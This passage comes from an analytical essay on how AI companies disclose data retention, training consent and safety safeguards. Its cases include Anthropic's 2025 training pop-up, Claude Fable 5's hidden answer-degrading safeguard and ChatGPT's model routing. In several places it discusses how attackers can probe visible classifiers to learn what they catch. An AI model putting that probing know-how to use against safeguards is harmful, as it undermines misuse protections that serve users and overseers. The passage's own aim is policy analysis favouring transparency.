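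The risk of exposure also grows with time. If the chance is 3 per cent a year, the cumulative chance passes 10 per cent in the fourth year. A retention rule may last that long, and the emails in which staff discussed how to present it may last longer.

An omission from a notice can come to light in several ways. Users may notice something in their logs, as the Codex subscriber did, and regulators can obtain internal documents, as the ACCC did from Google. A journalist can compare two versions of a policy in minutes. Every employee who handles the data for the second purpose knows the notice left it out, so the risk of exposure grows with the number of teams involved.

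A company can try to reduce the risk, *p*, by telling fewer employees or writing less down. But if the story comes out anyway, those precautions will make the company's conduct look deliberate, which raises *L* because people judge deliberate wrongdoing more harshly than mistakes.

Companies are also likely to underestimate *L*. Rogers and colleagues found that people who palter think it is more ethical than the people they mislead do. The people who draft a notice know each sentence is true, and may sincerely expect readers to see the notice as truthful.

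### What the sum leaves out

The sum includes only the company's gains and losses. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about her miscarriage because the notice led her to believe that only a small security team could read her chats, and a product analyst then reads the conversation. If nobody tells her and she keeps using the service, this counts as a success in the sum. But she told a stranger something she might have kept to herself, and the company gained because she was mistaken.

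A misleading safety notice can also harm other companies, and the company that issued it doesn't bear that harm. A user who discovers that one notice was misleading may doubt the next, even an honest one from a competitor that needs to keep logs for longer to stop an attack.

Legal penalties are part of *L*, but they are hard to estimate. Twitter paid $150 million partly because of an earlier order, and a company can be liable even if its customers never complain.

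The calculation's largest omission is that deceiving people is wrong even when it benefits the company. By that calculation, a company certain that nobody would ever find out should mislead everyone, which few people would accept. Misleading the woman was wrong because she was entitled to decide who read about her miscarriage, and the company made that decision for her by controlling what she knew. That would be true even if candid notices always lost customers.

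Honest notices do sometimes lose users' trust. Business customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule even though the company had announced it. A company that judges its notices only by how much people trust it afterwards will blame the wording and soften it. But if staff can now read what people type, some people should share less with the service, and a notice that leads them to do so has given them the information they needed.

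## Presenting the notice and the choice

Once a company has settled the facts and the reasons, it has to present them to users. The right design depends first on whether users have a choice, and with safety monitoring they often have none. If users could switch off the software that looks for attacks, attackers would be the most likely to do so, and the company would mostly be monitoring harmless users.

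### When there is no choice

A notice of a compulsory change should contain a sentence as plain as "You can't turn this off". People who object then need to know what they can do instead, and by when. For example:

> **From 1 March we will keep new chats for 90 days instead of 30.** Our safety team needs the longer record to trace attacks that people spread over several weeks. You can't turn this off. If you don't want us to keep your chats for that long, you can export them and close your account before 1 March.

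Two buttons could go under this text, "Close" and "Export my chats or leave". An "Accept" button would be wrong because the new period starts on 1 March whatever people press. It would also give the company millions of clicks that look like consent but might be weak evidence of it. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2026), does not treat accepting broad terms as consent if the terms mix descriptions of data use with unrelated matters.

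"Accept" is appropriate when a company rewrites its terms of service and needs users to agree to the new contract. The company should then put "Reject" beside "Accept" and explain what happens to users who reject the terms, even if their accounts will close.

European consumer authorities obtained a promise of this kind from WhatsApp after it updated its terms and privacy policy in 2021. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) complained that July. It alleged that WhatsApp was forcing users to accept, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced WhatsApp agreement to be more transparent*. The authorities wrote to the company in January, June and December 2022, and Ireland's regulator announced the outcome in *WhatsApp users in Ireland to benefit from more transparent information* (2023). For all future updates, WhatsApp agreed to:

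- explain in advance what it is changing and how this could affect users' rights;
- display the option to reject as prominently as the option to accept;
- let people dismiss the notice or put off reading it, and stop sending it again and again.

WhatsApp will tell users clearly when rejecting an update means losing the service, according to the European Commission's *Consumer protection*. The commissioner for justice, Didier Reynders, welcomed WhatsApp's promise to respect people's choices "instead of asking them each time they open the app".

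WhatsApp made these commitments after a dialogue, so they are not a finding that it broke the law, but the authorities can fine it if it doesn't keep them. They don't require it to let anyone stay on the old terms, so a company could keep all of them and still make every change compulsory, as long as it was open about that.

People who decide to leave must be able to do so without difficulty. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced WP29 in 2018, describes several obstacles in *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023). In one example, users who ask to delete their account are offered the choice to pause it instead, and the platform has preselected pausing. In another, users who stop to download their data never get back to the deletion page. In a third, users must type a reason for leaving before they can delete the account.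 The EDPB wrote the guidelines for social networks, but a chatbot company could easily make the second mistake, because people with years of chats will want a copy before they leave.

Some changes are only partly compulsory. The CPPA gives the example of an app that finds cheap petrol nearby. The app needs the user's location to work, so the company doesn't have to ask for consent to that use. If it also wants to sell the location to data brokers, it has to ask separately, and it may not make the sale a condition of the service. An AI company can likewise tell users plainly about the safety use and give them a real choice about the product use.

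### What people read

Researchers have known for two decades that few people read a policy behind a link. *Bolder is Better* (Ebert, Ackermann and Scheppler, 2021) collects the earlier results. In 2002 about 0.3 per cent of Yahoo's users read its policy, rising to 1 per cent after a public row over privacy. In an experiment with an invented search engine, none of the 120 participants clicked on the policy link. In another, 26 per cent of people asked to join an invented social network opened its policy.

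People who open a long policy spend little time on it. The invented social network's policy was 7,977 words long and would take more than 28 minutes to read at a normal speed of 280 words a minute. Participants spent an average of one minute and 14 seconds on it, about 4 per cent of that time. In another experiment, researchers displayed a 451-word policy without requiring a click to open it, and people spent about a minute on it, more than half the time needed to read it. People also remembered more from a policy of about 300 words than from one of about 2,000.

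Ebert and colleagues then tested much shorter notices without telling people to read them. In January 2020, they recruited members of a German online panel to give feedback on a fictitious new fitness app. The participants clicked through a working demo in their browsers. The app's privacy notices were 54 or 55 words long and covered four practices.

The researchers varied where the notice appeared. Some people saw only a link to it, some saw it on its own screen, and some saw it in pieces at the bottom of the screens that introduced each feature. They also varied how intrusive the app's data practices were. In the mild version, the app kept location data encrypted on the phone, and in the intrusive version it stored the data unencrypted in the cloud and shared it with advertisers. A control group saw no notice. Afterwards, everyone answered eight multiple-choice questions about what the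 app did with data.

The table shows how many more questions people got right than the control group did by guessing. The reading times come from comparing how long each group spent in the app.

| Where the notice appeared | Extra correct answers, out of eight | Reading time, mild version | Reading time, intrusive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a link | 0.09 | Almost none | Almost none |
| At the bottom of feature screens | 1.10 | 1.7 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
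| Alone on its own screen | 2.24 | 7.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |

Only 16 of the 652 people who saw a link clicked it. People learned twice as much from the separate screen as from the notices on the feature screens. Ebert and colleagues had expected the feature-screen notices to work best, because people would read about location data while learning about the location feature. They concluded that a notice may have to interrupt people to get their attention.

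The control group, who read nothing, got 2.80 answers out of eight right when the researchers marked their guesses against the mild practices, and 1.35 when they marked them against the intrusive ones. Random guessing would have given 1.6. So people who haven't read a notice tend to assume that a company treats their data well, and a company that leaves an unwelcome change behind a link benefits from that mistake.

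A company that puts the notice behind a link also keeps its users' goodwill. On a six-point scale, people who saw the intrusive practices on a separate screen trusted the app 1.33 points less than the control group did and were 1.03 points less inclined to use it. Those who got only the link trusted the app as much as people who had seen no notice. Companies therefore face the same temptation as with favourable framing, but they need not word the notice as carefully because hardly anyone will see it.

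The experiment probably overstates how well short notices work. Of 2,844 people who followed the invitation, the researchers excluded 570, mostly for rushing or failing an attention check, and real users include many people who rush. Participants used computers, not phones, and gave the app no personal data. Even so, the best design raised their scores from about two correct answers to a little over four, so they still missed nearly half of a notice that takes about 12 seconds to read.

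Evidence on how to present the choice comes mostly from cookie banners, the pop-ups in which websites ask permission to track visitors. *Senseful Consense* (2026) reviews an experiment in which a highlighted "accept" button, preselected options, the position of the banner and the framing of the options all significantly affected what people chose. A 2022 survey cited in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) warns that many of these experiments were small, and that participants had got used to clicking "accept" because so many real banners give them no real choice. Users will bring that habit to other pop-ups, which is a problem for any company that uses one to ask an important question.

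### Channel, timing, first line and layers

**Channel.** Consumers should get a screen that contains only the notice. This fits WP29's advice to send a message devoted to the change, and Ebert and colleagues provide evidence for it. The company should also send an email, which reaches people who rarely open the app and gives everyone a copy to check later. For business customers, the email to the administrator matters more than the on-screen notice.

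**Timing.** Users who see a pop-up in the middle of a task will click whatever closes it fastest. It is better to show the notice at the start of a session and let users postpone it. One reminder shortly before the deadline is reasonable, but the EDPB warns against what it calls continuous prompting, in which users give in because they are tired of refusing.

A company can add a short reminder when a rule starts to matter. Ebert and colleagues cite research suggesting that people respond quite differently to app permission requests depending on when they appear. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a privacy panel that appeared while people used a chatbot. The researchers concluded that such tools could gradually get users to think about privacy as they chat. These reminders should supplement the separate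 screen, since the fitness app's scattered notices did worse alone.

The first line should state the change, with the new figure and the old one, because skimmers may read nothing else. For example, it could say "We will keep new chats for 90 days instead of 30." A line like "We're updating our privacy policy" is too vague because it could refer to any change. Google's "new features" heading was worse because it misled people.

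Most companies put a summary first and link to the details. That is sensible as long as the company assumes nobody will follow the link. If 2.5 per cent click, as in the experiment, only 25,000 of a million users will see the details. Any fact that might change someone's decision therefore belongs in the summary, which needs careful editing to stay under about 60 words. The linked page is a good place for the list of contractors, the appeals procedure and a comparison with the old policy.

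### Anthropic's consumer terms of August 2025

In 2025 Anthropic gave consumers a real choice about whether it could train on their chats, and the case shows how much the screen presenting a choice can matter. On 28 August it announced that it would start training its models on chats from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans, including sessions in its coding tool, Claude Code, if their settings allowed it. The change did not apply to business, government or education customers, or to people using Claude through the API. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that, until then, Anthropic had trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly turned the setting on.

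In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic said it wanted to use chats because they would help future models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It said they would also make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, which would strengthen its safeguards against scams and abuse.

Anthropic would keep chats for five years if users allowed training, and for 30 days, as before, if they refused. The five-year period also applied to feedback that users submitted on Claude's answers. Anthropic promised to filter or obscure sensitive data, and not to sell users' data or use deleted chats for future training.

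The new rules covered only new and resumed chats, so chats that users left alone stayed under the old rule. But someone who added one line to a chat from the previous year appears to have brought the whole conversation under the new rule, including whatever they typed when Anthropic was not training on it.

Existing users saw the choice in a pop-up. They could accept the new terms, which would then apply immediately, or wait. News outlets including heise, in *Opt-out required*, reported a deadline of 28 September. Anthropic later moved it to 8 October, which gave people 41 days instead of 31. After the deadline, users had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. Wheeler gives 25 September as the effective date of the new privacy policy and notes that Anthropic emailed users about the main changes.

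The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes the screen, which had a large black "Accept" button and a faint "Not now". A small toggle between the announcement and the button controlled training, and Anthropic had set it to on by default. Its label began "You can help". Anyone who pressed "Accept" without noticing the toggle agreed to the new terms, to training and to five years' retention.

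Anthropic presented the change as giving users more control. It wrote that it was "now giving users the choice" to allow training, that adjusting the setting was easy, and that people could change their minds at any time. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* similarly told readers that Anthropic would not turn on data collection automatically and that stopping it was "very easy". The Decoder called the design manipulative and argued that it clearly failed European standards for consent.

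Both accounts are partly right. Under Anthropic's terms, people who ignored the pop-up had not agreed to anything and would only have to choose before their next chat, although The Decoder wrote that anyone who did not opt out by the deadline would be allowing Anthropic to use their chats. If users could already turn training on, the choice wasn't new. Anthropic's phrase leaves out the part that was new, which was the default.

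The announcement was better than the pop-up. Anthropic stated the old and new periods, listed who was affected, and gave its commercial reason alongside the safety reason. The company also compares well with some competitors. King and colleagues found that OpenAI and Microsoft described ways to opt out of training, while Google and Meta described no clear way to do so. But people who read the announcement had probably already heard about the change, and everyone else relied on the pop-up.

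The safety reason also needed more explanation. A scammer can turn the toggle off, so an optional rule does little to catch scammers. Volunteers' chats can, however, teach a classifier what ordinary conversations look like so that it stops flagging them, and Anthropic's explanation included this. Readers who saw "scams and abuse" next to "five years" could easily have thought that refusing would make it harder to stop criminals.

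The toggle also did not control everything its label suggested. Anthropic explains in *Is my data used for model training?* that if it flags a chat for safety review, it may use the chat to train models for its safeguards team, whatever the user's setting. Anthropic has a good reason for this, because a misuse detector most needs to learn from flagged chats. But users cannot opt out, and someone who had just switched off "help improve Claude" would naturally think that Anthropic would not train anything on their chats.

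### Rules on dark patterns

Regulators have written a lot about screens like this one, though never for AI monitoring. The main US cases are about money. Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it of using confusing and inconsistent buttons that let players buy something with a single press. The company had also locked the accounts of customers who disputed the charges. The order forbids Epic from charging people through dark patterns or without their affirmative consent, and from locking them out for disputing a charge.

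In a larger case, the FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon argued that its designs met or exceeded industry standards and were clear to most customers (Fortune, 2025). In September 2025, on the fourth day of the trial, it settled for $2.5 billion (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). About $1.5 billion of that was for refunds to an estimated 35 million people.

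Under the order, Amazon must show a clear button for declining Prime, and that button may no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Amazon must also state the price, renewal and cancellation terms during sign-up, get people's express informed consent before charging them, and let them cancel by the same method they used to join. The wording ban is the part most relevant to a safety notice, because a refusal button labelled "No, I don't want to help stop abuse" would use the kind of wording the order forbids Amazon to use.

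Europe and California have broader rules, which cover personal data in general. The EDPB groups deceptive designs into six categories and gives each design a name. Most of the 2025 pop-up has a counterpart in its list and in the CPPA's regulations:

| Feature of the pop-up | EDPB's guidelines | California's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training already switched on | "Deceptive snugness": the most invasive option is the default | Failing to act does not count as consent |
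| Label "You can help improve Claude" | "Emotional steering": wording that makes people feel good about agreeing | A toggle must clearly indicate the user's choice |
| Large "Accept", faint "Not now" | "Hidden in plain sight": visual style that nudges people towards the invasive option | A more prominent "yes" button makes a choice unequal |
| One button for the terms and the training setting | Grouped options should not contain unrelated elements | Accepting broad terms does not count as consent to a specific use |

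The second row is the weakest case. "You can help improve Claude" is true, and it is mild compared with the wording the EDPB describes, which makes people feel scared or guilty. The other rows are harder to defend.

In *Avoiding Dark Patterns* (2024), the CPPA emphasises that a design's effect matters, whatever the company intended. If a company learns that its screen is misleading people and doesn't change it, the screen is a dark pattern even if nobody planned it that way. Any agreement obtained through it does not count as consent. The CPPA suggests that businesses ask whether the path to "no" is longer than the path to "yes". On the 2025 pop-up, agreeing to training took one click and refusing took two.

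Anthropic did not necessarily break the law in either place. The Decoder's argument depends on Anthropic needing consent, but the GDPR also allows companies to use personal data on other grounds, including a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh. Wheeler notes that Anthropic's policy cites a legitimate interest in making sure AI has a positive impact on society. If that ground holds, the ban on pre-ticked boxes may not apply directly, because it concerns consent. Anthropic would still have to treat people fairly and let them object, and the EDPB regards fairness as the starting point for judging any design.

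California's rule about a more prominent "yes" button is absent from the older text reproduced in Prighter's *Requirements for Methods for Submitting CCPA Requests and Obtaining Consumer Consent*. The state approved the amended regulations on 22 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, after the pop-up appeared. The older text already required equal choices, but less explicitly. A company also needs consent only for uses that people would not reasonably expect, or that don't fit the context in which they gave the data. Anthropic's users could argue that they had no reason to expect training on their data, because the company had not been doing it by default.

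None of these rules requires a company to offer a choice. A company could avoid disputes over how it presents one by making training compulsory and announcing it in a pop-up with an "OK" button, though it would then have to defend the change itself, for example under the FTC's unfairness test. Regulators should therefore be careful not to punish flawed choices so heavily that companies stop offering any.

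### What enforcement changed

Regulators have worked on cookie banners for years, so banners offer some evidence of whether rules about screens work. Guo (2026), in *ConsentDiff at Scale*, took monthly snapshots of 2,400 websites over nine months and used software to classify their banners. After regulators announced enforcement action, the share of sites with a visible "Reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points, and the share with pre-ticked boxes fell by 4.8 points. The two groups of sites being compared had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it more likely that enforcement caused the change. However, Guo does not name the enforcement actions, and the software often found no banner, including in 48 per cent of successful visits to American and Canadian sites.

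Other studies are less encouraging. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) found that familiar tricks, such as requiring several clicks to refuse, had persisted for several years, and it identified nine new ones. A study cited in *Senseful Consense* found that 86 per cent of the banners with a reject option on Germany's 500 most popular websites used visual nudges towards accepting. Enforcement seems to reduce the designs that regulators name, while companies that still want users to accept look for others.

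Guo also scores how well a site's banner matches its policy's promises. A visible "Reject all" button earns 0.4 of a point, options that start switched off earn 0.3, refusing in no more than two steps earns 0.2, and a way to change one's mind later earns 0.1. Guo designed the score for cookie banners, but it can be applied roughly to Anthropic's promise that users were always in control. The 2025 pop-up would score 0.3 out of 1, for letting users refuse within two steps and change their minds later. A visible "Reject all" button and options that start switched off would both have been easy to add.

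### The 2025 pop-up redesigned

Anthropic could have asked the same question fairly by splitting the pop-up into two screens. The first would cover only the new terms of service, which users had to accept to stay. It would list what was changing, give 8 October as the date, and have two buttons of equal size, "Accept and continue" and "Reject and close my account". A line of text would warn people to export their chats before closing their account.

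The second screen would deal only with training:

> **May we train Claude and our misuse detectors on your chats?** If you say yes, we will train on your new chats and any old ones you continue, and keep them for five years. If you say no, we will keep them for 30 days. Whatever you choose, we may keep chats flagged as possible misuse for up to two years and train our misuse detectors on them.

The text below the heading is 57 words long, about the length of the notices in the fitness app experiment. The heading states both purposes, and the last sentence covers the compulsory part, so people will see it before they answer. Two buttons below the text, "Yes, train on my chats" and "No, don't train on my chats", have the same size, colour and font, and neither is selected in advance. A smaller link reads "Decide later". Until people decide, Anthropic treats the answer as no, and it asks them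 one more time, a week before the deadline. After that it stops asking and leaves the setting at no, so it has no reason to lock anyone out.

When someone who agreed to training reopens a chat from before the change, a line appears above the text box: "If you continue this chat, we will train on all of it. Start a new one to keep it out." The person can ignore it, but the old conversation no longer becomes training data without warning.

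Fewer users would probably agree to share their data under this design, which is a real drawback for a company that wants the data to improve its models and its misuse detection. The case for sharing belongs in the linked details, including the point that ordinary chats help detectors avoid flagging harmless people.

Before launch, Anthropic should show both screens to a few hundred people on their phones, without telling them what the test is about. A day later, it should ask them what they chose, how long the company will keep their chats, and what happens to flagged ones. If many of those who pressed "Yes" can't remember the five years, Anthropic should put the five-year period in the heading and run the test again.

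## What may be left out for safety's sake

Users would learn from the redesigned pop-up that Anthropic may keep flagged chats, but not what makes its software flag a chat, because attackers could exploit that information. A company can use the same argument to withhold almost anything it would rather not discuss, but users still need to know what happens to their data and whether they are getting the service they chose.

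It helps to separate four things that a company could disclose about a safeguard:

- Existence: the company has a safeguard of this kind.
- Reach: which users, models and subjects it covers, what it does when it acts, and how often it acts.
- Action: it has just acted on this user's request.
- Detection: the signals, rules and thresholds that set it off.

Companies have the strongest case for keeping their detection methods secret and the weakest for hiding that monitoring exists, since most attackers already assume that a chatbot has filters. Companies can usually also safely disclose whom the monitoring covers, as OpenAI did before the Codex episode when it announced which developers its cyber monitors might affect.

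It is harder to decide whether to tell users when a safety system acts on their requests. A message such as "we blocked this" helps an honest user, who can rephrase the request or try another tool, but it also helps an attacker, who learns that the latest attempt failed.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with several new safeguards. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The same happened with suspected attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's promise in the launch post: "Users will be informed whenever this occurs."

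Another safeguard covered requests for help in developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic described it in the 319-page system card. Users who triggered it would not be notified or moved to a different model. Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answers less useful by changing the prompt or adjusting the model. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted Anthropic's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

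Anthropic had therefore disclosed the safeguard's existence and reach but hidden when it acted. The disclosure was so easy to miss that Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that the model's documentation didn't mention the restriction. People who had read only the promise in the launch post could reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 always notified them when a safeguard acted.

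The 0.03 per cent figure also understated how much the safeguard mattered to the people it affected. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, and the affected 0.03 per cent of requests came from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, then the safeguard would have weakened at least three in ten of those organisations' requests. The true share was probably much lower, because organisations that develop AI models are likely to send far more requests than average. But a laboratory deciding whether to rely on Fable 5 needed the figure for laboratories, which Anthropic did not give.

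AI researchers began to object within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several of their arguments in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models and writes Interconnects, called the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, said Anthropic would still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, suggested that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help.

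Howard objected to the restriction itself, so making it visible does not answer his objection. Willison also thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction. Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to filter biology and cybersecurity requests openly, and asked why it hadn't treated AI research the same way. The difference made him suspect that Anthropic was protecting its market position.

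Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time. With an invisible one, it said, it could aim more narrowly, release the model sooner and interrupt very few harmless requests. Anthropic called choosing the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

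In the rest of its statement, reproduced in frb1's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake) until the classifiers improved. It also told users how to report these mistakes.

Under the revised rules in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), app users see a message when Opus answers in place of Fable 5. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a category for the reason. Neither message explains how the classifier reached its decision.

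Anthropic's biology safeguard, which was visible from the start, gives some idea of how long the extra false positives last. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked. Two months later, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in testing. It told users that most everyday health questions would now go through, but that questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would not. This explained clearly what the safeguard covered but gave little help to anyone trying to get past the classifier. Professional biologists were still waiting for full access, so the burden of the broad safeguard eased much sooner for most users than for specialists.

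### ChatGPT's model switching

OpenAI had faced a similar row nine months earlier. On 2 September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send "some sensitive conversations", such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

Later that month, ChatGPT users noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not tell them when it switched models. One user's tests suggested that harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered a switch, as did questions about the chatbot's persona. According to Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, paying customers were especially annoyed because they could not turn the switching off, and one called the model menu "basically UI theater".

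Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he said the system switched models for one message at a time on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". In early October OpenAI started sending these messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant, which it said handled them as well as the slower reasoning model. OpenAI repeated in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

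OpenAI had announced the safeguard in advance but described its reach too narrowly, because many conversations touch on an emotional topic without showing acute distress. It disclosed a switch only to users who asked, which was weak because only people who already suspect a switch will ask.

| | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 after the reversal | ChatGPT, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | In the system card | In the system card and a public statement | In a blog post on 2 September |
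| Reach | AI-development requests, about 0.03% of traffic | The same subjects, with more false positives expected | First "acute distress", later "sensitive and emotional topics" |
| Action | Hidden | Shown every time | Revealed if the user asks |
| Detection | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

OpenAI's switching was more benign than Anthropic's hidden safeguard, because the replacement model was meant to help the user. OpenAI also had less reason to keep quiet about it, since people in distress are rarely trying to defeat a safeguard. A message reading "we think you are in distress" could upset someone, but OpenAI could have disclosed the switch without such a message by printing the model's name under each reply.

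### Two legal models

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with the same problem on social networks and other online services. Social networks sometimes "shadow ban" a user, hiding their posts or showing them to fewer people without telling the user. Leerssen (2023), in *An end to shadow banning?*, argues that a secret penalty is worse than an unexplained one, because users must know about a penalty before they can complain. On his reading, the Act bans the practice with limited exceptions.

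The Act's duties correspond closely to existence, reach and action. Services must describe in their terms the tools they use to moderate content, including algorithms and human review (Hannes Snellman, *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). They must also report on their automated tools, with indicators of accuracy and error rates. When a hosting service restricts a user's content or account, it must give that user a statement of reasons by the time the restriction begins (Prighter, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). These duties do not require a service to publish its detection thresholds.

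The Act's main exception to the duty to give reasons is for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, or spam. Leerssen sees two views of moderation behind this. One treats users as people living under rules, who need to know how the rules apply to them, and the other treats them as opponents in a security conflict, who should learn as little as possible. The Act takes the first view of nearly everyone and the second only of spammers.

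The Act may not apply to a chatbot's answers. The text published by the Council of the EU (2022) defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A chatbot stores chats, but its main job is writing replies, and deliberately weakening a reply doesn't hide anything the user has posted. So the duties are more useful to AI companies as a model than as a clear obligation.

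The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and, as Mayer Brown (2025) summarises, to justify any material change to it. Developers must also publish information about each new frontier model. They may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer that redacts a document must describe the kind of information removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years.

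This is a good rule for detection methods because readers can see that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the reason was genuine. The developer also has to distinguish a danger to the public from a trade secret, which matters in cases like Fable 5's, where critics suspected that a safety measure served a commercial purpose. The law firm ZwillGen warns companies that excessive redaction may undermine their disclosures.

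But SB 53 governs documents, so a developer can meet its duty to publish information about a model in a system card, where Anthropic put the passage on AI development, without showing users anything on their screens. The California rule is a good fit for disclosures about detection, while the European duty to give reasons fits disclosures about action.

### The case for hiding when a safeguard acts

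In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes the best argument for Anthropic's hidden safeguard, although he thinks the company was wrong to use it. If a company tells users whenever its classifier acts, an attacker can learn from each message what the classifier catches. To compensate, the company has to broaden the classifier, which then interrupts many more harmless requests. A hidden safeguard can stay narrow, so most honest users are better off.

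This argument is more persuasive than the usual case for secrecy because it appeals to the users' interests as well as the company's. It also fits the people Anthropic was worried about. Mowshowitz reports that the company's main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans do very little.

He replies that secrecy makes people suspicious, including many the safeguard never affects. Anyone who gets a strange answer about machine learning may wonder whether Anthropic weakened it. He imagines a hidden safeguard that acts on 0.03 per cent of requests but leaves people worrying about 3 per cent, and a visible one that acts on 0.3 per cent.

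By these rough figures, the visible safeguard affects 0.27 percentage points more requests but removes the worry from 3 per cent of requests. If both safeguards stop attackers equally well, the visible one is better for users as long as a worry is more than 9 per cent (0.27/3) as bad for them as an unwanted fallback. That seems likely, since a worried researcher may check the answer with another model or redo the work. But the 3 per cent is a guess. If people worried about only 0.3 per cent of requests, a worry would have to be more than 90 per cent as bad as a fallback for the visible safeguard to be better, and the hidden one could well be the better choice.

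The test understates the harm of secrecy because it counts a weakened answer and a visible fallback as equally harmful. A researcher who sees a fallback can use another tool, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may spend a week building on bad advice or publish a misleading comparison of models. Anthropic reported that 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts at one coding benchmark hit a visible safeguard and fell back to Opus 4.8. Outsiders running the same benchmark can count the fallbacks and allow for them, which they could not do if the safeguard were hidden.

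Secrecy also deprives the company of complaints about a safeguard's mistakes. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to make very few, but the people best placed to spot them would not have known that the safeguard had been applied. After the reversal, Anthropic asked users to report wrongly flagged requests to help it tune the classifiers.

Secrecy also works better against some people than others. A well-funded rival that has read the system card can look for signs of weakened answers. Leerssen notes that experts with enough data have detected hidden demotions on social networks, while most users cannot. Anthropic also had other ways to catch people probing its safeguards, since it had introduced 30-day retention for the same models.

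Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company trains its models to avoid some subjects, and users can't see this happening either, so he thinks critics are objecting only to the degree of secrecy. He has a point, since a model may give a bland answer because of its training and not mention why. But training affects everyone who uses the model, and outsiders can test the result. The Fable 5 safeguard judged an individual request and weakened the answer to it. The person who sent the request had a much stronger claim to be told, because the judgment might have been wrong.

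The available evidence therefore does not justify the hidden safeguard, though keeping action against users secret could sometimes be right. The company would need to show that nearly everyone the safeguard catches is an abuser, and that someone caught by mistake would lose very little. The European exception for spam roughly meets those conditions. A chatbot has less need of such an exception because it can refuse to write the spam.

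### How long each part can stay secret

A company should disclose a safeguard's existence and reach, though in an emergency it may take up to 15 days to announce a new measure. It can describe the reach in broad categories and round figures. It should give the share of requests affected among all customers and among the people most likely to notice.

If a safeguard blocks a request, switches the model or limits an answer, the user should learn of it immediately. The message can be brief and give only a category, such as "cybersecurity", as the reason. When OpenAI cuts off a developer over suspected cyber misuse, it returns an error code that names the policy.

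If a reviewer reads someone's chats because of a threat and the service they get stays the same, the company can wait before telling that person, to protect the victim or an investigation. The delay needs a limit, or the company will keep saying it is still investigating and never tell them. Thirty days is reasonable if somebody outside the safety team has to approve each extension.

Detection methods can stay secret for as long as the details would help people evade the safeguard, which may be years. The company should review each year whether secrecy is still needed and let an outside auditor see the full text. It can publish details once they become harmless, for instance when it retires a classifier.

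A company could put all this in a short public rule:

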